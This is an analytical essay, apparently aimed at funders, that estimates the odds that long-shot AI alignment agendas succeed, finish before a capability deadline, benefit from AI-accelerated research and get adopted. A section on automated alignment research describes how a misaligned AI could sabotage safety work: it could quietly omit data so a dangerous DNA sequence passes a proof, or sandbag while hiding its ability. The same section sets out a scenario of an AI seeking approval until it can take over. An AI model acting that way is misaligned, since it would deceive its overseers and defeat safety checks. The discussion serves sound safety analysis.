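Suppose a funder lists 20 past programmes that tried to build something nobody had built before, and judges that two succeeded. (This example is invented, like the others.) The simplest estimate is 2/20, or 10%, but the same method would give 0% for a list with no successes, which can't be right.

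The usual correction is to start with a uniform prior. Before looking at the record, the funder treats every possible success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n programmes, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

> (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Two successes in 20 cases give an estimate of 3/22, or about 14%. With so few cases the true rate is uncertain, with a 90% chance of being between about 4% and 27%.

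The funder then looks more closely and finds that one of the two successes met only a revised goal, and the other began with a method that already worked.

| Comparison class | Successes | Programmes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, with revised goals allowed | 2 | 20 | 3/22 = 14% |
| All 20, judged by their original goals | 1 | 20 | 2/22 = 9% |
| Only those that began without a working method, judged by their original goals | 0 | 12 | 1/14 = 7% |

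Being stricter lowers the estimate only up to a point. If the funder narrowed the class to three programmes that had all failed, the formula would still give 1/5, or 20%. The estimate stays that high because a uniform prior starts at 50%, which is far too hopeful for a moonshot, and three failures aren't enough to correct it.

A larger record would give a better prior. If the funder uses a success rate of one in ten, close to the figure for drugs, and gives it the weight of ten programmes, the three estimates become 3/30, 2/30 and 1/22, or about 10%, 7% and 5%.

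So a reasonable starting range is about 5–14%, and 10% is a fair round figure towards the upper end. The low estimates are too strict in one respect, because they count only programmes that succeeded on schedule, and some technologies succeed years after the programme ends. On the other hand, people forget failures, and most alignment agendas have less to build on than a drug in trials. Starting at 10% is therefore slightly generous, which is acceptable as long as the funder then makes proper deductions for lateness and low adoption.

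The probabilities of the conditions listed earlier for the invented agent-checking programme multiply to 6% with the grant. Raising the chance of an adequate world model from 30% to 50% would make that 10%, and both the 30% and the 50% are guesses. The worked example therefore uses 10% from here on as the chance that the agenda ever reaches its technical goal if it gets the grant. The grant still adds 2 percentage points, so the chance without it is 8%.

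### If nothing is really comparable

A critic could object that alignment has no proper comparison class, because nobody has ever had to control something more capable than people, possibly with only one attempt. Drug companies can test a new candidate after the last one fails, and the researchers who sequenced the human genome weren't studying something that could try to deceive them.

The objection is right about the differences, but it doesn't give the funder a better starting probability. Without any comparison, a supporter's 50% and a sceptic's 0.1% are both just opinions. Most of the differences make alignment harder, so they are reasons to start below 10%.

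The funder can also check how precise the starting probability needs to be. If the grant's added chance is proportional to the starting probability, and everything else in the invented programme stays the same, the programme breaks even at a starting probability of 4%. The funder therefore doesn't have to choose between 8% and 12%, but should worry if the most similar past efforts succeeded only 2% of the time.

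The funder can also look for comparisons for parts of the programme. No one has a base rate for "solving alignment", but people have built models of protein binding before, and the funder can check how often those models met their stated accuracy on new data. Sempere and Coefficient Giving both found that people who have done similar work, or good work generally, tend to do better. That could justify a higher starting probability for an experienced team, although a record of publishing papers is weaker evidence than a record of building things that work.

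Forecasters can't easily check their long-range judgement. A researcher at Coefficient Giving looked for studies of the accuracy of past long-range forecasts and found only a few, all with serious limitations. A new experiment would take at least ten years to give results. In the meantime, the funder can ask for forecasts about the next year or two, record their exact wording, and have someone other than the forecaster score them.

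## Discounting for the chance of arriving too late

The 10% starting probability is the chance that the hypothetical agent-checking programme ever reaches its technical goal, whether in 2029 or 2045. But a result is worth far less if it arrives after the deadline, the date when it becomes too late to affect how the first highly dangerous AI systems are built. A funder therefore also needs to estimate the chance that the programme, if it succeeds, does so before the deadline.

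### A race between two dates

The finishing date and the deadline are both uncertain, but a funder can estimate how likely the research is to finish on each possible date and how likely the deadline is to fall later. Suppose the research is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 20 years, and the chances that the deadline is further away than that are 54%, 29% and 8% respectively. The chance of finishing in time is the average of those three percentages, about 30%.

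The general formula does the same for every possible date:

> P(in time) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) × S(t) dt

f(t) is the probability density for the research finishing t years from now, and S(t) is the chance that the deadline is more than t years away. f(t) is conditional on the research eventually succeeding, because the 10% already accounts for the chance of failure. The formula treats the two dates as independent, although AI that speeds up alignment research would probably bring the deadline forward too.

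The simplest version uses exponential waiting times, which means that an event is equally likely to happen in any year, however long people have already waited. If the research takes 15 years on average and the deadline is 8 years away on average, then:

> P(in time) = 8 ÷ (8 + 15) = 35%

Both averages are assumptions. The worked example has so far used a guess of 30% for the chance of arriving in time. Using 35% instead raises the programme's net value from $18 million to $23 million. Each percentage point adds $1 million, and the programme breaks even at 12%.

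### Research that needs a minimum number of years

The exponential model overstates the chance that slow research will finish in time. It gives a 15-year programme a 6% chance of finishing in its first year, when the team is still hiring. About 21 percentage points of the programme's 35% chance of finishing in time come from cases where the research takes less than five years.

A better model adds a minimum. If the research needs at least m years, and the average is still 15, the chance becomes:

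> P(in time) = e^(−m/8) × 8 ÷ (8 + 15 − m)

The exponential term is the chance that the deadline hasn't passed by the end of the minimum time, and the other factor is the chance that the research then finishes before the deadline. With a minimum of five years, the overall chance of finishing in time falls from 35% to 24%. With a minimum of ten years it is 18%, and if the research takes exactly 15 years it is 15%. A funder who asks researchers only for their average estimate can therefore overestimate the chance of success by more than a factor of two. It helps to also ask how soon they could finish if everything went well.

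### Why money can't remove the minimum

A funder can shorten the research by hiring more people if the work splits into tasks that people can do at the same time, such as tracing neurons through thousands of brain images, but not if each step depends on the result of the last.

Suppose a theory-heavy agenda needs three new ideas. Each takes three years and builds on the one before, so the chain takes nine years. There are also 60 person-years of supporting work that any number of people can share. (These numbers are invented.)

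| Staff on supporting work | Time for supporting work | Time for the whole agenda | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 years | 12 years | 22% |
| 7 | 8.6 years | 9 years | 32% |
| 100 | 7 months | 9 years | 32% |

The last 93 people make no difference to the date. Starting a year earlier would raise the chance to 37%, which is one reason to fund such work before it looks urgent.

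Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar example about a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds that doubling a research team can also duplicate its work, and a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing. Better tools can raise the limit on how fast a team can progress. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once.

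More money can still pay for more attempts at a difficult step. If three teams look for the same missing idea in different ways, the chance that one of them finds it goes up, and the fastest may finish well ahead of the average. But the money then mostly improves the chance of technical success, so a funder shouldn't also count it as several years saved.

Agent foundations and brain-like AGI safety probably have long chains of this kind, because researchers have to get the concepts right before anyone can build on them. Guaranteed safe AI has more work that can be split among people, such as modelling separate power grids. Whole brain emulation also has a lot of divisible work, but it may arrive too late for this to help. If the first human emulation came in 2048, within Schons's optimistic estimate of the late 2040s, it would have about a 7% chance of arriving before a deadline with an average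 wait of eight years.

Trammell writes mainly about AI research, and the same limits could slow AI companies. Even a million AI researchers would have to wait for training runs to finish and avoid repeating each other's work. If these limits are tight, the deadline will come later.

### When forecasters expect the deadline

An average wait of eight years corresponds to a median wait of five and a half, which ends in mid-2032. Many prominent forecasts are earlier, but they refer to different things.

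Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that "minimal AGI" had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, then about two years away (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would also be capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, expects AGI, which he defines as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

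Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has become very good at, with well-defined problems and results that a computer can check. AI could therefore soon do that research itself and make years of progress in a single year.

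Two of Patel's guests disagreed about how soon AI will surpass human experts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 20%, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. Erdil doubts that AI systems with a fixed amount of computing power could keep improving themselves through many rounds.

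The philosopher Toby Ord's forecast fits the deadline best because he designed it for planning. He told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it wanted to is 2038. He calls this arrival "the deadline for alignment".

The table uses the same research assumptions for every forecast and treats the forecast event as the deadline. The wait for each event, counted from December 2026, follows an exponential distribution fitted to the forecast. Legg's "by 2028" and Patel's "by 2030" each count as a 50% chance by the start of the year named. The forecast from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, assumes nobody slows AI down and comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

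| Forecast | Event | Chance of finishing in time | With a five-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg: 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI | 9% | under 1% |
| Christiano: one in three within a year | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 14% | 3% |
| Kokotajlo: over 50% before 2029 | AI more competent than any human expert | at most 16% | at most 4% |
| Patel: by 2030 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | 22% | 10% |
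| Worked example: average wait of 8 years | The deadline | 35% | 24% |
| Ord: median 2038 | AI that could take over the world | 53% | 46% |
| Erdil: median 2040 | Full automation | 56% | 51% |

Definitions explain part of the gap. AI that can do what most people do may not be dangerous enough to count as the deadline. If the deadline is full AGI, arriving four and a half years after minimal AGI, Legg's 9% becomes about a third. With a five-year minimum, the figure rises from under 1% to about 9%, so slow research still looks like a poor bet.

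An exponential curve also fits these forecasts only roughly. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI in the next five years at about 20%, while the curve used in the table implies 26%. His range is very wide, with an 80% chance of arrival between 3 and 100 years from now, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected less, while company leaders had expected only slightly too much. In 2025 the leaders of three large AI companies gave dates for fully automated AI research ranging from mid-2027 to 2035, according to Arb Research. But being right about 18 months of AI progress is only moderate evidence that someone is right about when AI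 will become able to take over.

A funder who can't choose between forecasts should average the chances they imply. Suppose the funder thinks Patel and Ord are equally likely to be right. With a five-year minimum, the average of 10% and 46% is 28%, and the programme has a net value of $16 million. It would lose about $2 million if Patel were right and gain $34 million if Ord were right.

### The case for funding slow work

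In that example, 83% of the chance of finishing in time comes from Ord's forecast. Slow research can do little if the deadline is close, so most of its value comes from scenarios where the deadline is later. A funder who believes the deadline will probably fall before 2030 can still fund a ten-year agenda if a later deadline is reasonably likely and the agenda would matter a great deal then.

Ord makes this case for long projects in general. Writing a book and waiting for it to have an effect takes about five years. Since he sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI by then, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. These conclusions depend heavily on his forecast, though. Under the curve fitted to Patel's forecast, a five-year project keeps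 only about 32% of its value.

Slow worlds may also be worth more to a funder. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth about 30–50% more when AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. One reason is that a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. A later date also leaves more time to train researchers and start organisations. Forethought concludes that people who can do direct work now should concentrate on early dates, but that funders should plan for dates closer to 2035. It calls the paper a rough note and says a slightly different model could reverse the ranking of the scenarios.

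Governments could also push back the deadline. Christiano wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Ord prefers a moratorium that would stay in place until society saw a compelling case for lifting it, and he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to one. Many people doubt that either country could check the other's compliance. Ord points out that the Cold War powers solved this problem for bombers by sawing them in half on the runway, where spy planes could see them.

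In the worked example, a 20% chance of an agreement that adds ten years to the deadline raises the chance of finishing in time from 35% to 41%, or from 24% to 32% with a five-year minimum. A funder who counts this benefit needs a reason for the 20%. Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire if developers stockpiled computing power during it and raced when it ended.

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even an agenda that misses the deadline might help if AI systems could take over the unfinished work.

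### When the argument becomes an excuse

A researcher who enjoys slow work can use the same reasoning to ignore early deadlines. Ord himself warns against this, using the example of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. The mistake is even worse for anyone who agrees with Kokotajlo, because they think an early deadline is the most likely case.

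Work may also count for more if the deadline is early. An essay in Multiplier starts with a rough estimate, endorsed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, of when the most important decisions about AI will happen. It then adjusts for how much one person's work could affect them, since early on fewer people are working on the problem and it is clearer which companies and techniques matter. This adjustment triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third.

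| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

An agenda that can't finish before 2033 would miss 40% of the important decisions without the adjustment and 68% with it. According to the essay, the multipliers may be completely wrong, since they come from a survey that asked a slightly different question. But the point about crowding is sound, because if the deadline is in 2040, governments and companies will probably have spent years on alignment by then, and someone else may have solved the problem. In the worked example, if success under Ord's forecast were worth only a third as much, the gain would fall from $34 million to about $3 million.

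The essay also argues that research aimed at a late deadline faces the problem that the AI systems of 2040 may look nothing like today's. This objection is serious for tools built around one kind of neural network and weaker for a general theory of agents, although such a theory takes longer to develop.

MIRI judged alignment research too slow to finish in time, but not everyone has to plan for the same deadline. Ord wants people to specialise, with some preparing for an early deadline and others for a late one, so that the field covers both. This works only if someone checks the overall balance. A funder can help by writing down one set of deadline probabilities before reading any proposals and using it for all of them. Otherwise, the funder may assume an early deadline when judging a two-year project and a late one when judging a ten-year project, which would make both look better than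 they are.

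## Allowing for research done by AI

The 35% chance of finishing in time assumes that research continues at its present pace, but AI could make it much faster. During 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and several long-shot agendas consist largely of mathematics. However, a programme also has to work out which theorem would make an AI system safe, and there is much less evidence that AI can do that. The speed-up therefore depends on how much of a programme's work is proving theorems rather than deciding which ones to prove.

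### How good AI is at proving things

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group counts as one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

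It helps to know how many problems the model attempted. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on long-open problems. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

The 9% includes partial progress, and it applies to exact questions that someone had already written down. If each theorem has an independent 9% chance, an agenda that needs three particular theorems has less than a 0.1% chance of getting all three in one pass, while an agenda that could use any one of 50 has a 99% chance of getting at least one. An agenda with many useful questions to ask therefore has much more to gain from AI research.

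A funder also needs to know whether the proofs are right. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 manuscripts (22%) with Lean proofs two days after the release, and OpenAI promised to add more as it obtained them. A proof checker can catch small errors that people overlook. Without one, readers depend on specialists, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

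### An assumption that turned out to be false

Another result from October concerns two standard problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Many researchers assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and used that assumption in arguments about how hard other problems are.

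Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, proved both assumptions false. The exponents fall to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For 3SUM on a list of a billion numbers, the reduced exponent alone would save less than 2% of the steps. The method's large overheads may make it impractical in its current form.

Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee was using Claude to study open problems in cryptography, and had asked it to verify and improve constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, producing 16 million tokens (fragments of text) with no human input. The two authors had tried similar approaches without success. They simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, and an Anthropic model then checked the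 main results in Lean.

Claude did more here than answer a question it was given, although the assumptions it refuted had already been stated precisely. The result also affected many other problems, because researchers had spent years proving that a faster method for one problem would give faster methods for others, mostly to show that the problems were hard. An alignment agenda could prepare similarly by working out which conjectures would settle which of its questions.

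AI may also refute a conjecture that an agenda depends on, such as ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. That would be disappointing, but it could save the funder several years of spending.

### Programs that come with proofs

Guaranteed safe AI needs software that provably meets a specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI can write such software. The team included Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on provably safe systems. Each model received a formal specification and had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. It usually had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

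| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% | 68% |
| Rust, checked with Verus | 2,166 | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 27% | 18% |

Dafny and Verus fill in many proof steps automatically, while Lean needs more guidance. Bursuc and colleagues also think the models had learned Lean mainly from pure mathematics. The middle column overstates what any single model achieved, because it combines the successes of nine models. Most of the programs were also short, typically under 100 lines.

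These scores come from 2025 models, and current models would probably score much higher. On an older test, in which AI completes proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best score by a single model had already risen from 68% to 89% in a little over a year. Researchers are also moving to more realistic tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding tasks alongside a benchmark in which AI completes and repairs Lean proofs in an existing codebase.

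### Deciding what to prove

In the vericoding test, the AI didn't have to write the specifications. In a sample of successful solutions, the researchers found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were bad translations of the originals. So in roughly a quarter of the sampled successes, the program was proved to meet a specification that didn't properly capture what people had originally wanted.

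Such a mistake is easy to make. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. A proof of this would be valid, so a better proof checker would not catch the mistake.

The same could happen with an approved list of DNA sequences. AI might soon be able to prove that a synthesis machine makes only the sequences on the list, but the proof wouldn't show that the list is safe. In the invented programme, the proofs had an 80% chance of success, and with the grant there was a 6% chance of meeting all four conditions. If AI made the proofs certain to succeed, the chance of meeting all four would rise only to 7.5%.

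The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s plan has a similar gap. The plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. According to ARC, this requires a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good each output is. The function may be slow and impractical, but someone has to define it. AI could prove many theorems about estimation without making progress on that definition.

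The table gives a rough judgement of how the work divides.

| Agenda | Work that AI can speed up | Work that still needs human judgement or new data |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Code and proofs | Deciding whether the model and specification cover the real harms |
| Heuristic explanations | Settling stated conjectures; improving algorithms | Defining a catastrophe; choosing realistic inputs |
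| Agent foundations | Working out what a proposed definition implies | Choosing definitions that fit real AI systems |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Writing and running simulations | Predicting the motives of a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet |
| Cognitive emulation | Writing and testing the separate steps | Breaking expert thinking into steps people understand |
| Whole brain emulation | Tracing neurons through images | Measuring how living connections change |

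AI can help with the last column too, for example by searching for bad programs that meet a draft specification. But people have to recognise that those programs are bad.

### What has sped up in alignment so far

AI does not seem to have proved any theorem in alignment comparable to the October results. The best evidence that AI speeds up alignment research is for guaranteed safe AI, where the vericoding scores measure something the agenda needs. ARIA had already dropped a planned team because it expected help from AI.

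The signs at ARC are less direct. A researcher who had returned there wrote in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC's answers to basic questions about its plan were "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" in 2026 than in 2025. The researcher thought this would help ARC succeed or fail faster, but didn't credit AI with the improvement. ARC's contest for better estimation algorithms is well suited to AI, because entrants can compete on a defined problem without first agreeing on what alignment means.

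Nobody seems to have measured the effect of AI on agent foundations research. A funder can ask any team what AI did for it over the past six months, how long the same work would have taken without AI, and who checked the results. If a team can't name anything AI did, the funder shouldn't credit it with a threefold speed-up.

### Research that people can't check

Some AI proofs are already too long to read. Anthropic describes one by Claude that contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. Reading it at 1,000 lines an hour would take more than six years of full-time work. Nobody has to, because two independent programs checked it and it relies on only three standard axioms. A human reader mainly needs to confirm that the final statement and its definitions mean what they should.

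Most judgements about whether an AI is safe have no such checker. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on the right answer and "fuzzy" if they can't. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a more capable AI is fuzzy, and people may misjudge such fuzzy questions in consistent ways.

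Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could produce a convincing but false safety assessment even if the AI had no hidden aims. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that this is a test.

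The errors may also not be independent. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three pass it is 0.1%. If copies of the same AI designed all three around the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but they haven't all had identical training.

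A misaligned AI could also sabotage the work. To make a dangerous DNA sequence pass, it could leave one human protein out of the world model, and the proof checker would accept the result. Or it could do mediocre work while hiding that it was capable of better, which would be even harder to notice.

### Can checkable research help with the rest?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that these are serious problems but thinks there is "a real shot" at overcoming them. He distinguishes three kinds of work: tasks with a number to improve, ordinary science and mathematics, and conceptual research, where people must rely mostly on thinking about the question. People have a good record of judging ordinary science but a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism.

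Carlsmith's plan is to automate the checkable research first and use it to make the rest easier to judge. Large numbers of AI researchers could, for example, test methods for detecting deception, or study whether an AI trained on tasks with known answers also does well on tasks without known answers. He adds that AI companies face many of the same problems when they automate other kinds of research, so they have a commercial reason to solve them.

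A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on LessWrong questions how far this comparison holds. Companies can eventually judge AI capabilities research by results such as revenue, and can usually try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement and may allow no second attempt. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

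Another critic, whose argument Carlsmith restates in a discussion, expects companies to train AI to seek long-term human approval. The AI would produce good-looking work until it could take over. Training couldn't correct this, because nobody could penalise the AI after a takeover.

These replies are strongest against a plan that hands conceptual questions to AI and trusts the answers. They are much weaker against using AI to write proofs, because a small, independent program can check a proof whatever the AI's motives. This favors agendas built on mathematics, but the difficult questions in those agendas are often conceptual too, because they are about whether the mathematics applies to real AI systems.

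Carlsmith also considers using AI to speed up whole brain emulation, which could provide many fast, human-like researchers if other AIs proved untrustworthy as researchers. He thinks it would be unwise to count on this.

### What a threefold speed-up is worth

In the race example, the average wait for the deadline is 8 years. If AI makes all of the research three times faster from today, its average length falls from 15 years to 5:

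> P(in time) = 8 ÷ (8 + 5) = 62%

At $1 million per percentage point, the programme's net value rises from $23 million to about $50 million. Research with a minimum length gains even more. If the five-year minimum also falls to a third of its length, the chance rises from 24% to 57%.

But this assumes that AI speeds up everything. If only five of the 15 years consist of proving and coding, the average falls to 11.7 years and the chance rises to 41%. Even if AI could do those five years of work instantly, the chance would be only 44%. Reaching 62% would require AI to do ten of the 15 years of work instantly.

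The speed-up may also come late. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of taking control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts, partly because it would eventually need to align its own successors. That suggests there will be some period when such help is available, but it could be short. If research is three times faster only during the last L years before the deadline, the chance becomes:

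> P(in time) = 8/13 − (8/13 − 8/23) × e^(−13L/40)

| When research is three times faster | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| Never | 35% |
| Last six months before the deadline | 39% |
| Last year | 42% |
| Last two years | 48% |
| From today | 62% |

A year at triple speed produces three years of progress, so the programme gains only two years. If a team has ten years of work left and the deadline is eight years away, one year at triple speed lets it finish just in time. With only six months at triple speed, it reaches the deadline with a year of work left.

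These figures all assume that the deadline stays the same, but the same AI would probably speed up capabilities research too. If both kinds of research become three times faster from today, the average wait is 5 years for alignment and 2.7 years for the deadline, and the chance falls back to 35%. If alignment research becomes three times faster and capabilities research only twice as fast, the chance is 44%. A funder should therefore treat 62% as optimistic and ask why AI would speed up alignment research more than capabilities research.

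### What to pay for now

Posing problems looks like a good investment, since AI can attempt a well-stated question for the price of a few hours' computing. Researchers should write down conjectures whose answers would change what they do next, including any that would end the agenda if refuted. Choosing these conjectures takes skill, and a long list of easy questions would mostly produce theorems nobody needs.

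Specifications are worth funding for the same reason. A team can start in a narrow setting, try to break each draft, and record why it rejected the ones that failed. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work for AI to learn from, so such a record could also help train and test AIs that do alignment research.

Checking tools should include independent proof checkers and software that looks for useless or harmful programs that still meet a specification. People outside the team should review the definitions, preferably without help from the AI that wrote them.

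Waiting can be reasonable for routine proof-writing. Suppose AI will triple the pace of research in two years. A team that starts now has a 53% chance of finishing in time, while one that waits until then has a 48% chance. In the worked example, the difference is worth about $5 million, the same as the cost of ten researchers for two years. Waiting then roughly breaks even, but only if AI can later do everything the team would have done. If people have to choose the definitions first, AI will have nothing useful to prove until they do.

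Better AI can also reduce the value of a grant while making the agenda more likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of technical success rises to 20% with the grant and 19% without it, because other people can now use AI to do the same work. The grant then adds 1 percentage point instead of 2. Even with a 62% chance of finishing in time, its net value is about $19 million, compared with $23 million without the speed-up. For the ten-person programme, this favours hiring biologists and people who can write specifications now, and saving most of the proof-writing budget for computing later.

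## Asking whether a finished moonshot would be used

Suppose the invented agent-checking programme succeeds in 2030, before the deadline. If every AI company decides not to use the checker because it slows their agents down, the world is no safer than if the research had failed.

The main reason not to use a finished moonshot would be the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of using the safer method. markovial and Dakara write that nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there is no tax, but that at the maximum tax, alignment removes all of a system's usefulness, so the only choices are unaligned AI or no benefit from AI. Real methods probably fall between these extremes. According to *Alignment tax*, Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax and finding methods that reduce it.

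### Money, delay, capability and staff

The tax has four parts: money, delay, lost capability and staff retraining. In an invented example, a company's biology agent earns $100 million a year, and the company considers making it submit its DNA orders to the checker. Running the checker costs $3 million a year, and wrongly blocked orders lose another $5 million a year. Installation delays the agent's next version by a month, which costs about $8 million, and retraining staff costs $1 million. The tax is $17 million in the first year and $8 million a year afterwards.

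If new customers worth $20 million a year would buy only from a company with such a checker, the company would install it for commercial reasons. Otherwise, a manager who installs it gives up 17% of the year's earnings for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

Nobody seems to have measured the tax for the long-shot agendas, so the table gives rough judgements of how large it would be compared with continuing to use today's large models. The emulation costs are the estimates given earlier.

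| Agenda | Money | Delay | Lost capability | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Perhaps 2–3 times the usual cost for software that needs proofs, plus the world model | Months for each new setting | Slightly slower; can't take useful actions that it can't prove safe | Some specialists |
| Cognitive emulation | Moderate, because people design the steps | Perhaps a year or more behind the best models | Large for work that people can't break into steps | Most engineering teams |
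| Brain-like AGI with social instincts | Low if the company is already building brain-like AGI; otherwise the cost of starting again | Little, or many years | Unknown | Little, or nearly everyone |
| Whole brain emulation | Tens of billions of dollars, then $20,000–80,000 an hour | Until the late 2040s or later | Very large, since the first emulations would be at human level at best | A new workforce |

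Guaranteed safe AI has an advantage over the other agendas because a developer can put a gatekeeper around a model it already has, while the others require a different kind of AI. For brain-like AGI, adoption depends mostly on who builds the first such system, because a company that has already chosen that design would need little extra effort to use a better reward function.

### What verified software cost

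Verified software is the best evidence of what guaranteed safe AI might cost to adopt. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that keeps programs from interfering with each other. By 2009, its developers had proved that its code meets its specification.

*Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post from the team, puts the cost of designing, building and proving the kernel at less than $400 per line of code, excluding one-off spending on tools. A similar kernel without a proof cost a third to a half as much. The maker of another high-assurance kernel estimated about $1,000 per line using traditional methods. Proof was therefore expensive by ordinary standards, though cheap for critical software.

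Most of the cost was labour. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or half a person-day per line. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives 11 person-years for the proof and counts another nine for better tools separately. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, thinks it could repeat the whole project, including design, in under ten person-years.

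seL4 was only about 10% slower than an unverified kernel at passing a standard message between programs, taking 227 processor cycles instead of 206. But experts in formal methods were scarce. A 2006 study cited by Fisher and colleagues estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 in the world.

### The helicopter tests

HACMS was a DARPA programme that tested whether such software could keep attackers out of real vehicles. At the start, professional hackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight and broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself.

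Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. The hackers had six weeks and all the source code, but couldn't break in. In a harder test on the helicopter, DARPA gave the hackers control of the camera software from the start. They still couldn't reach any other system, even when they attacked in flight with two test pilots on board. The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

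Retraining was also manageable. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Boeing's own engineers did most of the helicopter's re-engineering, using tools that the verification researchers supplied.

These results are encouraging for gatekeepers because they show that a small proved component can confine an untrusted program. However, the tests excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The rule was also easier to state than a rule about which DNA sequences are harmful.

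### Ten years later

Good test results have not been enough to make verified software common. Abstracts from the seL4 Summit (2026) describe seL4 projects at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on satellites, and at the engineering company ABB, which has been evaluating it for industrial control systems. The Chinese carmaker NIO began mass production of a car with an seL4-based system in September 2024, about 15 years after the proof. QNX, a commercial microkernel with no comparable proof, is in over 275 million cars.

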